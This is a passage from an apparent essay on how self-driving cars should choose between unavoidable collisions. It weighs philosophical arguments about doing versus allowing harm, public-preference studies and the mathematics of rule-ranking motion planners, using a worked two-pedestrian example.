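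Another argument for staying in lane does not depend on the distinction. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice in this kind of dilemma, because of how tyres grip and how little the car can know. The two-pedestrian case partly supports this. Once the grip used for steering is included, a car that swerves hits B at about 29 km/h, only about 3 km/h slower than the impact if it stayed in lane. A real car would rarely be certain enough about two people's movements to rely on such a small advantage. But "always" is too strong for the case as described, because the car knows exactly where both people are and swerving still gives the slower impact.

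### Can a machine do harm at all?

Woollard considers a more radical objection, which is that the car shouldn't be judged like a human driver because moral rules against doing harm apply only to agents. Lightning can kill people without violating anyone's rights. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whose work Woollard discusses, argue that autonomous machines are more like natural disasters than people because machines lack the conscious beliefs and desires needed to act for reasons. If they are right, only the results of what a machine does can be good or bad, and the best result in the two-pedestrian case is the slower impact.

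Even these philosophers think building a machine that will kill someone is hardly less wrong than killing the person yourself. The rule against harm would therefore still apply to the engineers if it didn't apply to the car, so these philosophers don't conclude that engineers should simply build machines that produce the best results.

Woollard's own answer uses a case, retold in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, about a car taking a dying passenger to hospital along a narrow road. A pedestrian is stuck in the road ahead. If the car stops, the passenger will die. If it continues, it will kill the pedestrian. One person dies either way, yet the car clearly ought to stop. The simplest explanation is that driving on would do harm, while stopping would only allow it.

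The case is persuasive, and it shows that equating staying on course with allowing harm is misleading. Here, the car does harm if it continues along its path. If it brakes, it allows harm, but only because it can stop before it reaches anyone, which the car in the two-pedestrian case cannot do.

Woollard leaves open whether the car, its owner or its maker does the harm. People have had a century to develop a shared understanding of what drivers do through their cars, but they don't yet have one for driverless cars. Society may have to decide the matter by convention. The philosopher Christian List, by contrast, thinks a driverless car could count as an agent in its own right, much as a company can. On that view, the rule against doing harm would apply to the car directly.

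The permission to allow harm is harder to extend to a machine. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks requiring the car to intervene would be too demanding.

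Woollard argues that a human driver can object to having to use their own body to protect strangers, but an empty car has no comparable claim. If the law protected the owner and the technology worked, society could require empty cars to minimise deaths as a condition of using the road. Killing the motorcyclist might still be wrong, but the reason would be the motorcyclist's right not to be killed.

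The car would carry its passengers into danger without their having to do anything. They can therefore object that the car would be harming them, which is a stronger complaint than having to help.

### Dropping the duty to prevent harm

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) keeps something like the first rule but drops the second, giving the car a responsibility to "not initiate a collision rather than to prevent harm".

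Gerdes and Thornton's reasoning is partly practical. To prevent harm, a car would need a definition of harm and a way to predict who would suffer it. Its sensors may not even detect which way a cyclist is facing, so a detailed forecast of the cyclist's injuries would be of little use. To avoid collisions, the car only needs to detect and classify objects, which cars could already do, with some mistakes, when Gerdes and Thornton wrote.

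The change also means that the car doesn't have to protect others by entering a crash that would not otherwise have involved it. Without this limit, a car might have to consider ramming a speeding van to keep it away from a crossing. The car would be acting on a prediction, and if the van had been about to brake, the car would have caused the only crash. Other drivers would also find it hard to share a road with cars that might intervene at any moment.

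The drawback is that the car has no duty to help even when helping would be easy. An empty parked car would be allowed to let the runaway van hit people, although blocking it would damage only some bodywork. The rule would also forbid Winfield and colleagues' robot from gently bumping into someone to keep them out of a hole. A limited duty to help might prevent the worst of these outcomes, for example one that applies only when the car is empty and its path is clear of people.

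A rule that forbids collisions instead of harm has another gap. Suppose a car swerves round a dog and forces a cyclist into a lamp post. The car has touched nobody, so it has obeyed the rule, but most people would say it harmed the cyclist. Gerdes and Thornton mention in a footnote that a car avoiding one accident could make a collision between other vehicles unavoidable. They suggest that communication between vehicles and a suitable choice of constraints could prevent this. That might work for connected cars, but a cyclist has no radio link to the car.

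They also acknowledge that their approach will not always produce the least costly outcome. For example, a car might cause serious property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They think people might accept this in return for a car that clearly puts human life first.

None of this resolves the two-pedestrian case, because the car would initiate the collision whether it hit A or B, and the rules Gerdes and Thornton build on this idea give all pedestrians and cyclists the same priority. Dropping the inaction clause removes conflicts between harming one person and failing to rescue another, but the remaining rule still forbids every available trajectory when each one hits someone.

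### Do trolley cases help with self-driving cars?

Some philosophers think this way of reasoning is a distraction, partly because such dilemmas will hardly ever happen. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma. If it is moving too fast for that, it probably also lacks the control to choose.

The two-pedestrian case gives him some support. The car reaches A about 0.6 seconds after it starts braking. In that time, a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² would move it only about 75 centimetres, so it could avoid A only if A had barely stepped into its path. Even if the car used all its grip for steering and none for braking, it would move only about a metre sideways.

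Keeling replies that a case can be useful even if it never happens. Physicists use a law about ideal gases, whose particles take up no space, even though no such gas exists. Similarly, a simplified dilemma can isolate one morally relevant fact. If harm were all that mattered, the surgeon would have to kill the visitor for their organs. That is plainly wrong, so something besides harm must matter, including in decisions about cars.

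The comparison with physics is limited. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law, but nobody has a similar way to measure the error in applying a moral judgement about trolleys to traffic. Still, Keeling needs only the claim, which is hard to deny, that a fact doesn't stop mattering just because the situation becomes more complicated.

A more serious objection is that the person at the switch in a trolley case knows exactly what will happen, while a self-driving car can only estimate probabilities. Nyholm and Smids made this argument in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They added that trolley cases set aside moral and legal responsibility, which nobody can ignore after a real crash. Goodall made a similar point about risk the same year.

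Keeling answers with the standard method for choosing under uncertainty, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A probability measures only how likely an outcome is, so someone still has to decide how bad it would be. In the two-pedestrian case, if squared impact speed is the measure of harm, hitting A scores 78 and hitting B scores 46. Suppose B will certainly stay put, but A has a probability p of jumping clear. Braking in lane then has an expected score of 78 × (1 − p).

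If harm to B counts the same as harm to A, the car should stay in lane once p is above about 0.41. If harm to B counts one and a half times as much because B was safe, swerving scores 69 and the threshold falls to about 0.12. Better sensors could improve the estimate of p, but they could not settle whether to use the extra weight. A trolley case might show that some extra weight is right, but it is hard to see how it could show whether that weight should be 1.5 or 3.

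Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases suit a car that follows explicit rules, while engineers increasingly use systems that learn from data. Keeling concedes that this objection rules out putting trolley cases straight into software and having it calculate the right answer. He thinks the cases should be used to work out what makes a decision right, so that engineers, philosophers and others can take it into account during design.

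Keeling uses a principle from the philosopher Frances Kamm, who has written some of the most detailed work on the trolley problem, as an example of what the trolley literature can offer. The principle forbids killing someone merely as a means to saving others but can allow a death that results from the rescue itself, as when a bystander diverts the trolley. According to Nyholm, though, Kamm stresses the differences between trolley cases and real crashes. The people on the tracks are equally innocent, whereas someone in a real crash may have caused the danger. She adds that many of the popular car dilemmas miss the questions the trolley problem was designed to examine.

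Nyholm now thinks comparing crashes to trolley cases is almost bound to be useful, because even listing the differences shows what matters in real crashes. Most comparisons would be useful in that way, so the two-pedestrian case is better evidence that trolley cases help. Without Foot's driver and Thomson's bystander, it would be easy to mistake braking in lane for letting a collision happen.

These dilemmas are less helpful for thinking about what happens before the emergency. Nyholm recounts that the novelist Dorothy Allison responded to dilemmas about who gets the last lifeboat by asking why there were not more lifeboats. In the two-pedestrian case, the equivalent question is why the car was going so fast. That question may well matter more for road safety, but someone still has to program how cars respond to the emergencies that happen anyway.

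### What people think the car should do

Himmelreich's remaining objection is that a society divided over ethics needs a compromise between its members rather than a philosopher's solution. This is a reason to find out what people prefer.

The largest study is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors two possible outcomes of a crash and asked what a self-driving car should do. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The scenes differed in who could die and whether the car had to swerve to save them. Other things being equal, visitors spared people about 6 percentage points more often when the car could save them by staying on course. This was the weakest of the nine preferences the researchers measured. The preference for saving more people was about 50 points, and for saving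 humans over pets nearly 60.

This suggests that people hardly care whether the car swerves in these scenes, where its brakes have failed and staying on course means driving into people at full speed. The outcomes were also certain. The study is therefore weak evidence of how people would judge a car that brakes hard in its lane without knowing exactly what will happen.

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) came closer to that situation in two experiments with 1,638 participants. In the first, a car could either make an emergency stop in its lane or swerve, and each option might lead to a collision with a different road user. The researchers varied the collision probabilities and sometimes withheld them. Participants paid attention to the probabilities when they had them, but tended to treat staying in lane as a reasonable default, even when it did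 not minimise expected harm. In the second, participants judged the car after a collision. Learning of a bad outcome affected their view of swerving more than their view of staying in lane.

However, people may judge a machine differently when it could rescue someone. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) described a runaway mine train with four miners on board. A repair worker, either a human or a robot, could switch it onto a side track, where it would kill one miner. Participants expected the robot to switch the train more than they expected the human to, and they blamed the robot more if it didn't. The robot is a bystander, so the result is more relevant to the inaction clause than to the choice between A and B. It suggests that a company might face more blame than a human would if its car did nothing while people died. That fits Woollard's view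 that an empty car has less excuse for not intervening.

These studies measure what people accept, which matters in practice. The Moral Machine researchers argue that agreement among ethicists would be useless if the public refused to use the cars. But people's preferences are not always consistent. As Nyholm reports, the same research group found that people want others' cars to minimise total harm but their own car to protect its passengers.

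A popular rule can also be unjust. Visitors to the Moral Machine preferred to save people of higher social status, but few would accept that as a reason for a car to hit someone poor. Keeling argues on similar grounds that a good policy may need broad acceptance, but that broad acceptance is not enough to make a policy good. The philosopher John Harris goes further, saying that society should settle matters of life and death through careful moral and legal deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoon scenarios.

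Public expectations can still affect what a car ought to do, if Woollard is right that conventions partly determine how the rule against harm applies to machines. If everyone knew that every self-driving car brakes in its lane unless the way around is clear, cyclists and pedestrians could plan around that behaviour. A car that swerved into B would then also break an expectation B had relied on, which would give B a stronger complaint than B has today. This would not show that braking in lane was the best convention.

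## How does the car choose when it cannot obey every rule?

Even if everyone agreed on what the car should do about A and B, engineers would still have to express the answer in a form a planner can calculate. Many planners treat the choice as an optimization problem, in which software called a solver searches for the trajectory with the lowest total penalty that stays within set limits. Small differences in how engineers set up that search can change which pedestrian the car hits.

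### Why hard constraints fail

With hard constraints, the problem has this general form:

*Minimise J(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every rule i.*

Here x is a trajectory and J(x) is its cost, which might cover jerky steering and straying from the planned path. Each gᵢ(x) measures how far the trajectory exceeds rule i's limit. For a speed limit, gᵢ(x) is the car's speed minus the limit, so it is positive when the car is speeding.

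Gerdes and Thornton see good reason to treat avoiding collisions as a hard constraint. Engineers could instead make the penalty for hitting a pedestrian a million times as large as the penalty for turning the wheel, but they want the car to avoid the pedestrian however sharply it has to steer. A hard constraint achieves that whenever a safe trajectory exists.

In the two-pedestrian case, every trajectory violates the constraint for A or the constraint for B, so the problem is infeasible and the solver returns no solution. The car is still travelling at 50 km/h and needs a braking and steering command. Adding rules makes this failure more common because each new constraint removes some of the remaining trajectories.

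The usual repair is to make the constraints soft. Each rule gets a slack variable sᵢ, which is the amount by which the planner lets the trajectory exceed the limit, and the planner pays for any slack it uses:

*Minimise J(x) + ρ₁s₁² + ρ₂s₂² + …, subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0 for every rule i.*

The weights ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on set the penalty for breaking each rule. A solution now exists even when every trajectory hits someone, because the slack can grow until the constraint holds. Physical limits such as maximum braking remain hard constraints, because the car cannot exceed them whatever the penalty.

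Gerdes and Thornton point out that this approach combines two traditions in ethics. As long as the car can obey all its rules, it behaves as deontologists recommend, treating some actions as forbidden whatever they would achieve. When the rules conflict, it behaves more like a consequentialist and compares how bad the outcomes are.

Squaring the slack can make the car break a rule slightly even when it could obey it. Suppose the car chooses the path with the lowest total penalty, cutting a corner lowers that total by 2 for every metre the car crosses the line, and the penalty weight is 100. Crossing by s metres then changes the total by 100s² − 2s, which is lowest at s = 0.01, so the car crosses the line by a centimetre although it could have stayed in its lane. With an unsquared penalty, the change would be 100s − 2s, which is lowest at zero. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous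 Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* uses squared penalties anyway because they make the solver more reliable, although they leave even its safety constraints slightly violated.

### Three rules about collisions

Someone still has to decide which rules deserve the highest penalties. Gerdes and Thornton propose a ranking modelled on Asimov's laws:

1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
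2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would break the first rule.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would break the first or second rule.

The ranking depends on what the car would hit, not on how badly anyone would be hurt. Injuries are hard to predict, and Gerdes and Thornton also worry about the incentives that such predictions would create. They cite Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists and picks the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. If every car did that, wearing a helmet would make a rider a target. Similarly, a car that aimed for the sturdiest vehicle nearby would penalise people who had bought safer ones.

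The three rules do not mention the people inside the car. If a car could avoid brushing a cyclist only by driving into a concrete wall at 50 km/h, the rules would require it to hit the wall, because the wall is merely an "other object". That is reasonable for an empty taxi, but it could kill a passenger in an occupied one.

Gerdes and Thornton note that owners are unlikely to appreciate a car that sacrifices them to reduce total harm. They also note that a car designed mainly to protect its occupants might do too little to protect pedestrians, since hitting a pedestrian usually injures the occupants less than hitting another vehicle. But their ranking doesn't specify which of these concerns should take priority. A designer could add a rule against hitting anything solid at high speed, as a rough substitute for predicting the occupants' injuries, but it would be hard to decide whether to rank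 it above or below the rule about pedestrians.

### Weighted sums and strict priority order

Gerdes and Thornton suggest enforcing their ranking by giving the higher rules larger penalties. The car then minimizes a weighted sum, which can lead to a different choice than a strict priority order would. Suppose a car must either hit a pedestrian at 2.2 m/s (8 km/h) or hit another car at 10 m/s (36 km/h). If the violation score is the square of the impact speed, and the weights are 10 for pedestrians and 1 for vehicles, the penalty is about 48 for hitting the pedestrian and 100 for hitting the other car. The weighted sum therefore selects the pedestrian, while a strict order that ranks pedestrians above vehicles would select the other car.

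| Option | Violation score | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Touch the pedestrian at 2.2 m/s | 5 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Strike the car at 10 m/s | 100 | 1 × 100 = 100 |

The weighted sum results in touching the pedestrian because that option totals 50, less than the 100 for striking the car. A strict priority order compares the options on the top rule first. Striking the car scores zero on that rule and touching the pedestrian scores 5, so this method results in striking the car, however fast that collision would be.

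Neither answer is obviously right. Squared speed does not account for the seat belts and airbags that protect people in cars, which is a good reason to give pedestrians extra weight. In this example, any weight above 20 would make the sum give the same answer as the strict order. But a car following a strict order would crash into another car at 30 m/s to reduce the impact on a pedestrian from 2.2 to 2.1 m/s. Few people would want that, so a strict order needs some tolerance for differences too small to matter.

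A very large pedestrian weight comes close to the strict order, but no finite weight matches it exactly, because a slow enough touch always gets a lower penalty than the crash. With a weight of 1,000, that happens below about 0.3 m/s, and with a weight of a million, below 0.01 m/s. Nobody would worry about a collision at one centimetre per second, so the difference matters little. But very large weights can cause numerical problems. Gerdes and Thornton warn that when some penalties are orders of magnitude larger than others, the calculation can produce rapidly changing steering commands or extreme manoeuvres.

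The two-pedestrian case is different because both options break the top rule. Under a strict ranking, the car therefore chooses the option with the lower violation score for that rule. Braking in lane scores about 78 and swerving about 46, so the car swerves into B. It would also swerve under a weighted sum unless the penalty for leaving the lane were very large, since the pedestrian weight multiplies both scores equally. Giving B's score extra weight because B was safe until the car swerved would keep the car in its lane only if that weight were above about 1.7.

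These comparisons assume that someone has ranked or weighted every rule and that the planner knows the scores for certain. Neither is always true.

### Searching for the least bad trajectory

The examples so far compare two options, but a real planner must search countless trajectories. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls this search "minimum-violation synthesis" when each rule carries a penalty and the goal is to minimize the penalties.

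An early approach was to score each plan by the rules the car kept. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) gave each rule a reward that the robot earned only by satisfying it completely, and their algorithm found the plan with the largest total. Because the rewards are added together, three minor rules worth 4 points each can outweigh a major one worth 10. The method also doesn't distinguish between breaking a rule slightly and breaking it badly.

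Two overlapping teams measured the size of a violation. Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, planned for simplified models in which a robot moves between separate states. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, extended the method to a car moving continuously. Their score depends on how much of a trajectory one would have to delete for the rest to obey the rule, so ten seconds on the wrong side of the road counts ten times as much as one second.

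The planner sorts its rules into classes and compares trajectories on the highest class first. In one test, the first class was avoiding the pavement, the second was not crossing a solid line, and the third was driving in the correct direction and not crossing a dotted line. An early solution crossed the solid line twice, with violation scores of 0, 2 and 48.1 on the three classes. With more computing time, the planner found a trajectory that crossed it only once and scored 0, 1 and 25.2. In Singapore, a driverless golf cart running the planner overtook a stalled vehicle at about 10 km/h and returned to its lane.

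This method ranks traffic rules but treats avoiding collisions as a hard constraint, so its planner discards any trajectory that passes through an obstacle. If A and B blocked every path, the planner would find no trajectory it could use.

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, allow the planner to relax the collision rule too, but only as a late resort. One of their examples has three classes: avoiding collisions at the top, lane keeping and the speed limit in the middle, and comfort at the bottom. The algorithm tries them in this order:

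1. It enforces every rule.
2. If that is impossible, it relaxes comfort.
3. It restores comfort and relaxes lane keeping and the speed limit.
4. It relaxes both of the lower classes.
5. It restores both and relaxes only the collision rule.
6. It goes on to relax the collision rule together with one or both of the others.

The algorithm stops as soon as it finds a solution. This works well if the car can avoid a collision by crossing a line or braking sharply. But in the two-pedestrian case, the first four steps fail because every trajectory hits someone. The fifth step then finds a trajectory that stays in the lane and brakes only as hard as the comfort rule permits. If that limit were 3 m/s², the car would hit A at about 44 km/h instead of 32 km/h.

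This conflicts with how Xiao and colleagues compare trajectories. By their definition, if two trajectories break the same top rule, the one with the smaller violation score is better. If the score is squared impact speed, hard braking is better than gentle braking, and swerving into B is better than both. The order of relaxation therefore needs a small correction. Once the planner has to break the collision rule, it should relax every rule below that one and make the collision as mild as possible before considering comfort.

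Trying combinations also takes time, since N classes can require up to 2ᴺ attempts. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by turning the whole ranking into one reward. The planner gives a trajectory a bonus for each rule it keeps, and each bonus is larger than all the lower ones combined. With three rules, the bonuses are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, so a trajectory that keeps only the top rule earns more (8.12) than one that keeps only the other two (6.05).

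Another term measures the average margin by which the trajectory keeps or breaks the rules. It can change the reward by at most 2.01, which is less than the gap of 2.07 between 8.12 and 6.05. It only affects the ranking of trajectories that keep the same set of rules.

To search quickly, the planner compares 7,776 rough manoeuvres, built from combinations of accelerating, braking and steering, then refines the best one. In simulation, it produced a new plan about 7 to 10 times a second.

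But each bonus depends only on whether a rule is kept or broken, so both trajectories lose the collision bonus. If staying in the lane is the next rule, braking in lane earns that bonus and swerving does not, so the car hits A even though the impact with B would be slower. A comfort rule would make this worse, because once a collision was certain, the planner could gain more by braking gently than by reducing the impact.

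Designers could fix this by splitting the collision rule into several. They could rank "no collision above 30 km/h" below "no collision", followed by the same rule for 20 and 10 km/h, and keep all of these above the lane rule. Swerving into B at 24 km/h would obey the 30 km/h rule and braking in lane would break it, so the planner would choose to swerve. A car that ranks avoiding collisions above staying in its lane could therefore hit either pedestrian, depending on whether its software measures how bad a collision is or only whether one happens.

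### What newer planners have achieved

Another way to follow a strict order is to solve for one rule at a time. The planner finds the trajectory that best satisfies the top rule, then moves on to the next rule without doing any worse on the first, and so on down the list. Because it ignores the lower rules while working on the higher ones, it can settle on a trajectory that no small change would improve, even though a quite different one would be better.

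*Lexicographic Descent*, by Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), keeps every rule in the calculation from the start. It uses a weighted sum but gradually changes the weights, so that each rule becomes less important relative to the one above it. If this continued forever, no improvement on a lower rule could justify violating a higher one. The researchers prove that the method then approaches points where no small change improves compliance with the top rule, though these may not be the best trajectories overall.

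Penlington and colleagues compared the newer method with the older one-rule-at-a-time method in 150 simulated scenes based on recorded traffic. The five rules, from highest to lowest priority, covered collisions, staying on the correct carriageway, the speed limit, arriving on time and keeping to the lane. The methods tied in 117 scenes. In two of the other 33, the car using the older method left the road and stopped.

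The researchers also built 15 versions of a scene in which a car cuts in front of the self-driving car and brakes to join a traffic jam. Changing lanes breaks the lowest-ranked rule but helps the car arrive on time, which ranks higher. With Lexicographic Descent, the self-driving car changed lanes in 14 versions and did better under the ranking in 13. With the older method, it always stayed behind the jam.

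Across those 15 versions, however, Lexicographic Descent's average violation of the collision rule, which also covers keeping a safe clearance, was 0.0038, against 0.00006 for the older method. Both numbers are small, but under a strict order a worse score on the top rule should outweigh any gain in arrival time. The researchers' comparison of individual scenes ignored differences below 0.001 on each rule, and a few bad runs may account for much of the average.

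The weights also never became very unequal. The planner stopped after 480 steps, when each rule counted only about 2.2 times as much as the one below it, and the top rule about 22 times as much as the lowest. If the rule against hitting pedestrians ranked just above the rule against hitting vehicles, those weights would still make the car hit a pedestrian at 2.2 m/s rather than another car at 10 m/s. The strict order holds only in the theoretical limit, and a car has to act long before the planner reaches it.

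The controller in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC*, published in July 2026, uses penalty weights and does not aim for a strict order. Its developers, most of them at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, sort the constraints into four weighted tiers: safety (10⁸), traffic regulations (10⁵), comfort (10²) and efficiency (1). The controller plans three seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second, and each tier has a single slack variable at each step.

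The weights still allow trade-offs between tiers. The controller is designed to keep 3 metres between the car's centre and the centre of any other road user it tracks. Coming about 1.7 centimetres too close carries the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by about 11 km/h, so the controller gives up the 1.7 centimetres if keeping them would mean speeding by more than that. Under a strict order the car would speed instead, which seems less sensible here.

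Fast calculation was a central aim because the controller makes a new plan ten times a second. On a workstation, the solver typically needed 28 milliseconds, but its slowest run took 5.74 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 80 metres. The developers therefore set the solver to stop after 90 milliseconds and return its best answer so far. This limit took effect in about 12 percent of runs and cut the longest time to 104 milliseconds.

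In 150 simulated scenes from Waymo's public collection of recorded traffic, the controller averaged 93.6 percent compliance across 16 safety and traffic rules. A replay of the original human driving averaged 93.7 percent, and two simpler planners averaged 91.8 and 91.5 percent. The controller did about 2 to 3 percentage points worse than the human drivers at staying on the road surface and keeping to the speed limit.

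The developers also checked whether ranking the tiers mattered, or whether large penalties were enough on their own:

| Penalty weights for the four tiers | Compliance compared with human driving |
|---|---|
| 10⁸, 10⁵, 10², 1 | 0.04 percentage points lower |
| 10⁴ for all | 0.91 percentage points lower |
| 10⁸ for all | 1.03 percentage points lower |

This is good evidence that the ranking helps in ordinary conflicts. Raising every penalty equally did not help, presumably because it doesn't make the planner break minor rules first.

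The design is less suited to cases like that of A and B, because its collision constraint measures distance, not impact speed. If the car cannot avoid hitting A, driving straight on at 50 km/h keeps it within 3 metres of A for about 0.4 seconds, while braking as hard as in the two-pedestrian case keeps it there for about 0.7 seconds. The controller adds up its penalty over time, so this term alone would give braking a larger penalty than driving on.

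The shared slack creates another problem. If A and B stood side by side, the slack would depend only on the person the car came closer to, so the penalty for hitting both at once would be no higher than for hitting one. Separate slacks and a score based on impact speed would fix both problems, but the extra variables would slow the calculation.

### Rules beside learned planners

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC* argues that learned planners handle large amounts of data well but offer little insight into how they handle individual rules. The paper's controller records how much it relaxes each constraint in every planning cycle. After a crash, an investigator could use this record to see that the car relaxed lane keeping before safety, and by how much.

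A car can still use explicit rules alongside a learned model. As described earlier, Waymo's cars generate trajectories with a learned model, and a separate layer checks each one against physical limits and traffic laws. A layer that only accepts or rejects trajectories has the same weakness as a hard constraint, because it cannot choose one when they all fail. It also needs to rank the failed trajectories, and it could use the scores and penalties described above to do so.

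One of the simpler planners in the Torc tests ranks candidate plans and has no learned part. It creates 15 candidates by combining three sideways positions with five speed profiles. It simulates each for three seconds, scores them on safety, progress, comfort and speed, and starts following the one with the best score. A learned model could supply the candidates instead, but the planner could then choose only from that model's candidates. If none of them included emergency braking, the car would not brake hard, however the rules ranked them.

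Rules also matter because the human driving that models learn from is an imperfect guide. In the recorded scenes, the human drivers met a rule requiring a gap of at least 2.5 seconds to the vehicle in front, along with a minimum time to collision, only about 86 percent of the time. The developers admit that some of their thresholds need adjusting, so this doesn't prove that the humans drove dangerously. But a model trained to copy these drivers would also learn their following distances, unless other training or a separate rule corrected it.

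Rules can also be used to grade a trajectory after the car has driven it, whatever kind of planner produced it. Xiao and colleagues propose a test that fails a trajectory if their software can find a better one under the ranking. They concede that this may be too harsh, since even a tiny improvement means a fail, and suggest adding a "provisional pass" that would prompt a closer look. With squared impact speed as the score, a car that braked in its lane and hit A would fail if the software found the swerve into B.

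## What if nobody has agreed which rule comes first?

The planners described so far need a rank or a weight for every rule, and often nobody has agreed on one. Almost everyone ranks protecting human life above staying within a painted line, but people don't agree on whether a car should pass a stopped van too closely or cross the line to give it more room. The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues allow for this by leaving some pairs of rules unranked. The car still has to pass the van, so someone has to rank those pairs before it drives.

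### How a rulebook compares two outcomes

In the comparison below, r(x) is the violation score of outcome x under rule r. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, but if everyone else's movements are known, each trajectory the car could take leads to one outcome.

Censi and colleagues want each rule's score to remain useful when the car has to break that rule. For a speed limit, they suggest scoring the time spent above it, perhaps multiplied by the most the car exceeded it by. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. A rulebook has no hard constraints, so it can still rank outcomes when all of them are terrible.

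Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less than y does. In symbols, x ≲ y when:

*for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y).*

Here r′ > r means r′ ranks above r. Only a gain on a higher-ranked rule can make up for a loss on a lower one. If x ≲ y holds but y ≲ x does not, x is better. If both hold, x and y have the same score on every rule. If neither holds, they are incomparable.

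A strict priority order is the special case in which every pair of rules has a ranking. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes weighted sums as the case in which all rules rank equally. Equal rank allows engineers to merge the rules into one weighted score, but merging is an extra step, because the definition above never lets a gain on one rule make up for a loss on an equally ranked one.

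Censi and colleagues also prove that the comparisons never form a circle, with x better than y, y better than z and z better than x. If they did, a planner could keep switching between trajectories, like the rescue robot, even if nothing in the scene changed.

### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the method with an obstacle in the car's lane, four possible trajectories and four rules. To keep the example simple, three of the rules score 1 if the car breaks them and 0 if it doesn't. The fourth rule's score is the length of the path.

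| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: continue until the obstacle blocks the way | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c: cross the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d: cross it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest. It places lane keeping and clearance between them but does not rank those two against each other.

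Trajectory b is longer than a, but it is better because it avoids the blockage, and avoiding the blockage outranks path length. Trajectories c and d are also better than a, because avoiding the blockage outranks lane keeping too. Trajectories c and d differ only in length, so c, the shorter one, is better.

That leaves b and c, which are incomparable. Trajectory b does worse on clearance, and the only rule above clearance is blockage, which both trajectories obey. Trajectory c does worse on lane keeping, and blockage cannot offset that either. Path length favours b but ranks too low to decide between them. Trajectory b is also incomparable with d, even though c is better than d, which is the pattern used in Chang's small improvement test.

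One added priority completes the order:

| Added priority | Trajectories from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping above clearance | b, c, d, a |
| Clearance above lane keeping | c, d, b, a |

The researchers tried both versions on the planner for their Renault Zoe test car, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. With lane keeping first, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle. With clearance first, it crossed the boundary.

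Engineers could also rank the two rules equally and merge them. If both had the same weight, b and c would tie on the merged rule, and b would then win on path length. If clearance had slightly more weight, c would win.

Merging rules may be better when the scores measure distances instead of being only 0 or 1. Under a strict order with lane keeping first, the car would pass five centimetres from the stopped vehicle to avoid crossing the line by one centimetre. But a merged rule needs a weight, and that weight can change the path as much as a ranking can. In another test, where a stationary vehicle near a junction obstructed a lane change, the researchers merged a penalty for changing lanes too near the junction with a penalty for turning sharply. The planned path depended on the constant that balanced the two.

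### Adding detail without reversing earlier decisions

Censi and colleagues allow three ways to refine a rulebook:

1. Add a priority between two rules that had none.
2. Merge equally ranked rules into one, as long as the merged score rises whenever either original score rises. A weighted sum with positive weights meets this condition.
3. Add a new rule below all the existing ones.

They prove that if x was better than y before any of these changes, it is still better afterwards.

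Adding a priority is safe because it leaves the existing priorities in place. Wherever x did worse than y on one rule, x made up for it by doing better on a higher rule, and that rule still ranks higher.

Merging is safe for a similar reason. If x does worse than y on the merged rule, x must do worse on at least one of the original rules. But x makes up for that loss by doing better on some higher rule, which also outranks the merged one.

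A new rule ranked below all the others can break a tie between two outcomes, but it cannot reverse an earlier decision, because the chosen outcome already does better on a higher-ranked rule.

Where a new rule is ranked can change which path is preferred. In the obstacle example, c beats d only because it is shorter. Suppose engineers add a comfort rule, and d is more comfortable because its curve is gentler. If comfort goes at the bottom, c still wins. If it goes above path length, d wins. If comfort and path length are not ranked relative to each other, c and d become incomparable, and a later decision could favour either.

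This complicates one use that Censi and colleagues propose, which is to write an international rulebook and then add local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. Driving on the correct side should clearly outrank comfort. If the international rulebook already includes comfort, the local rule has to go above it, and the guarantee no longer applies. Rulebook writers can avoid this by adding safety rules first, then local traffic law, and comfort last.

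### What unranked rules cost in computation

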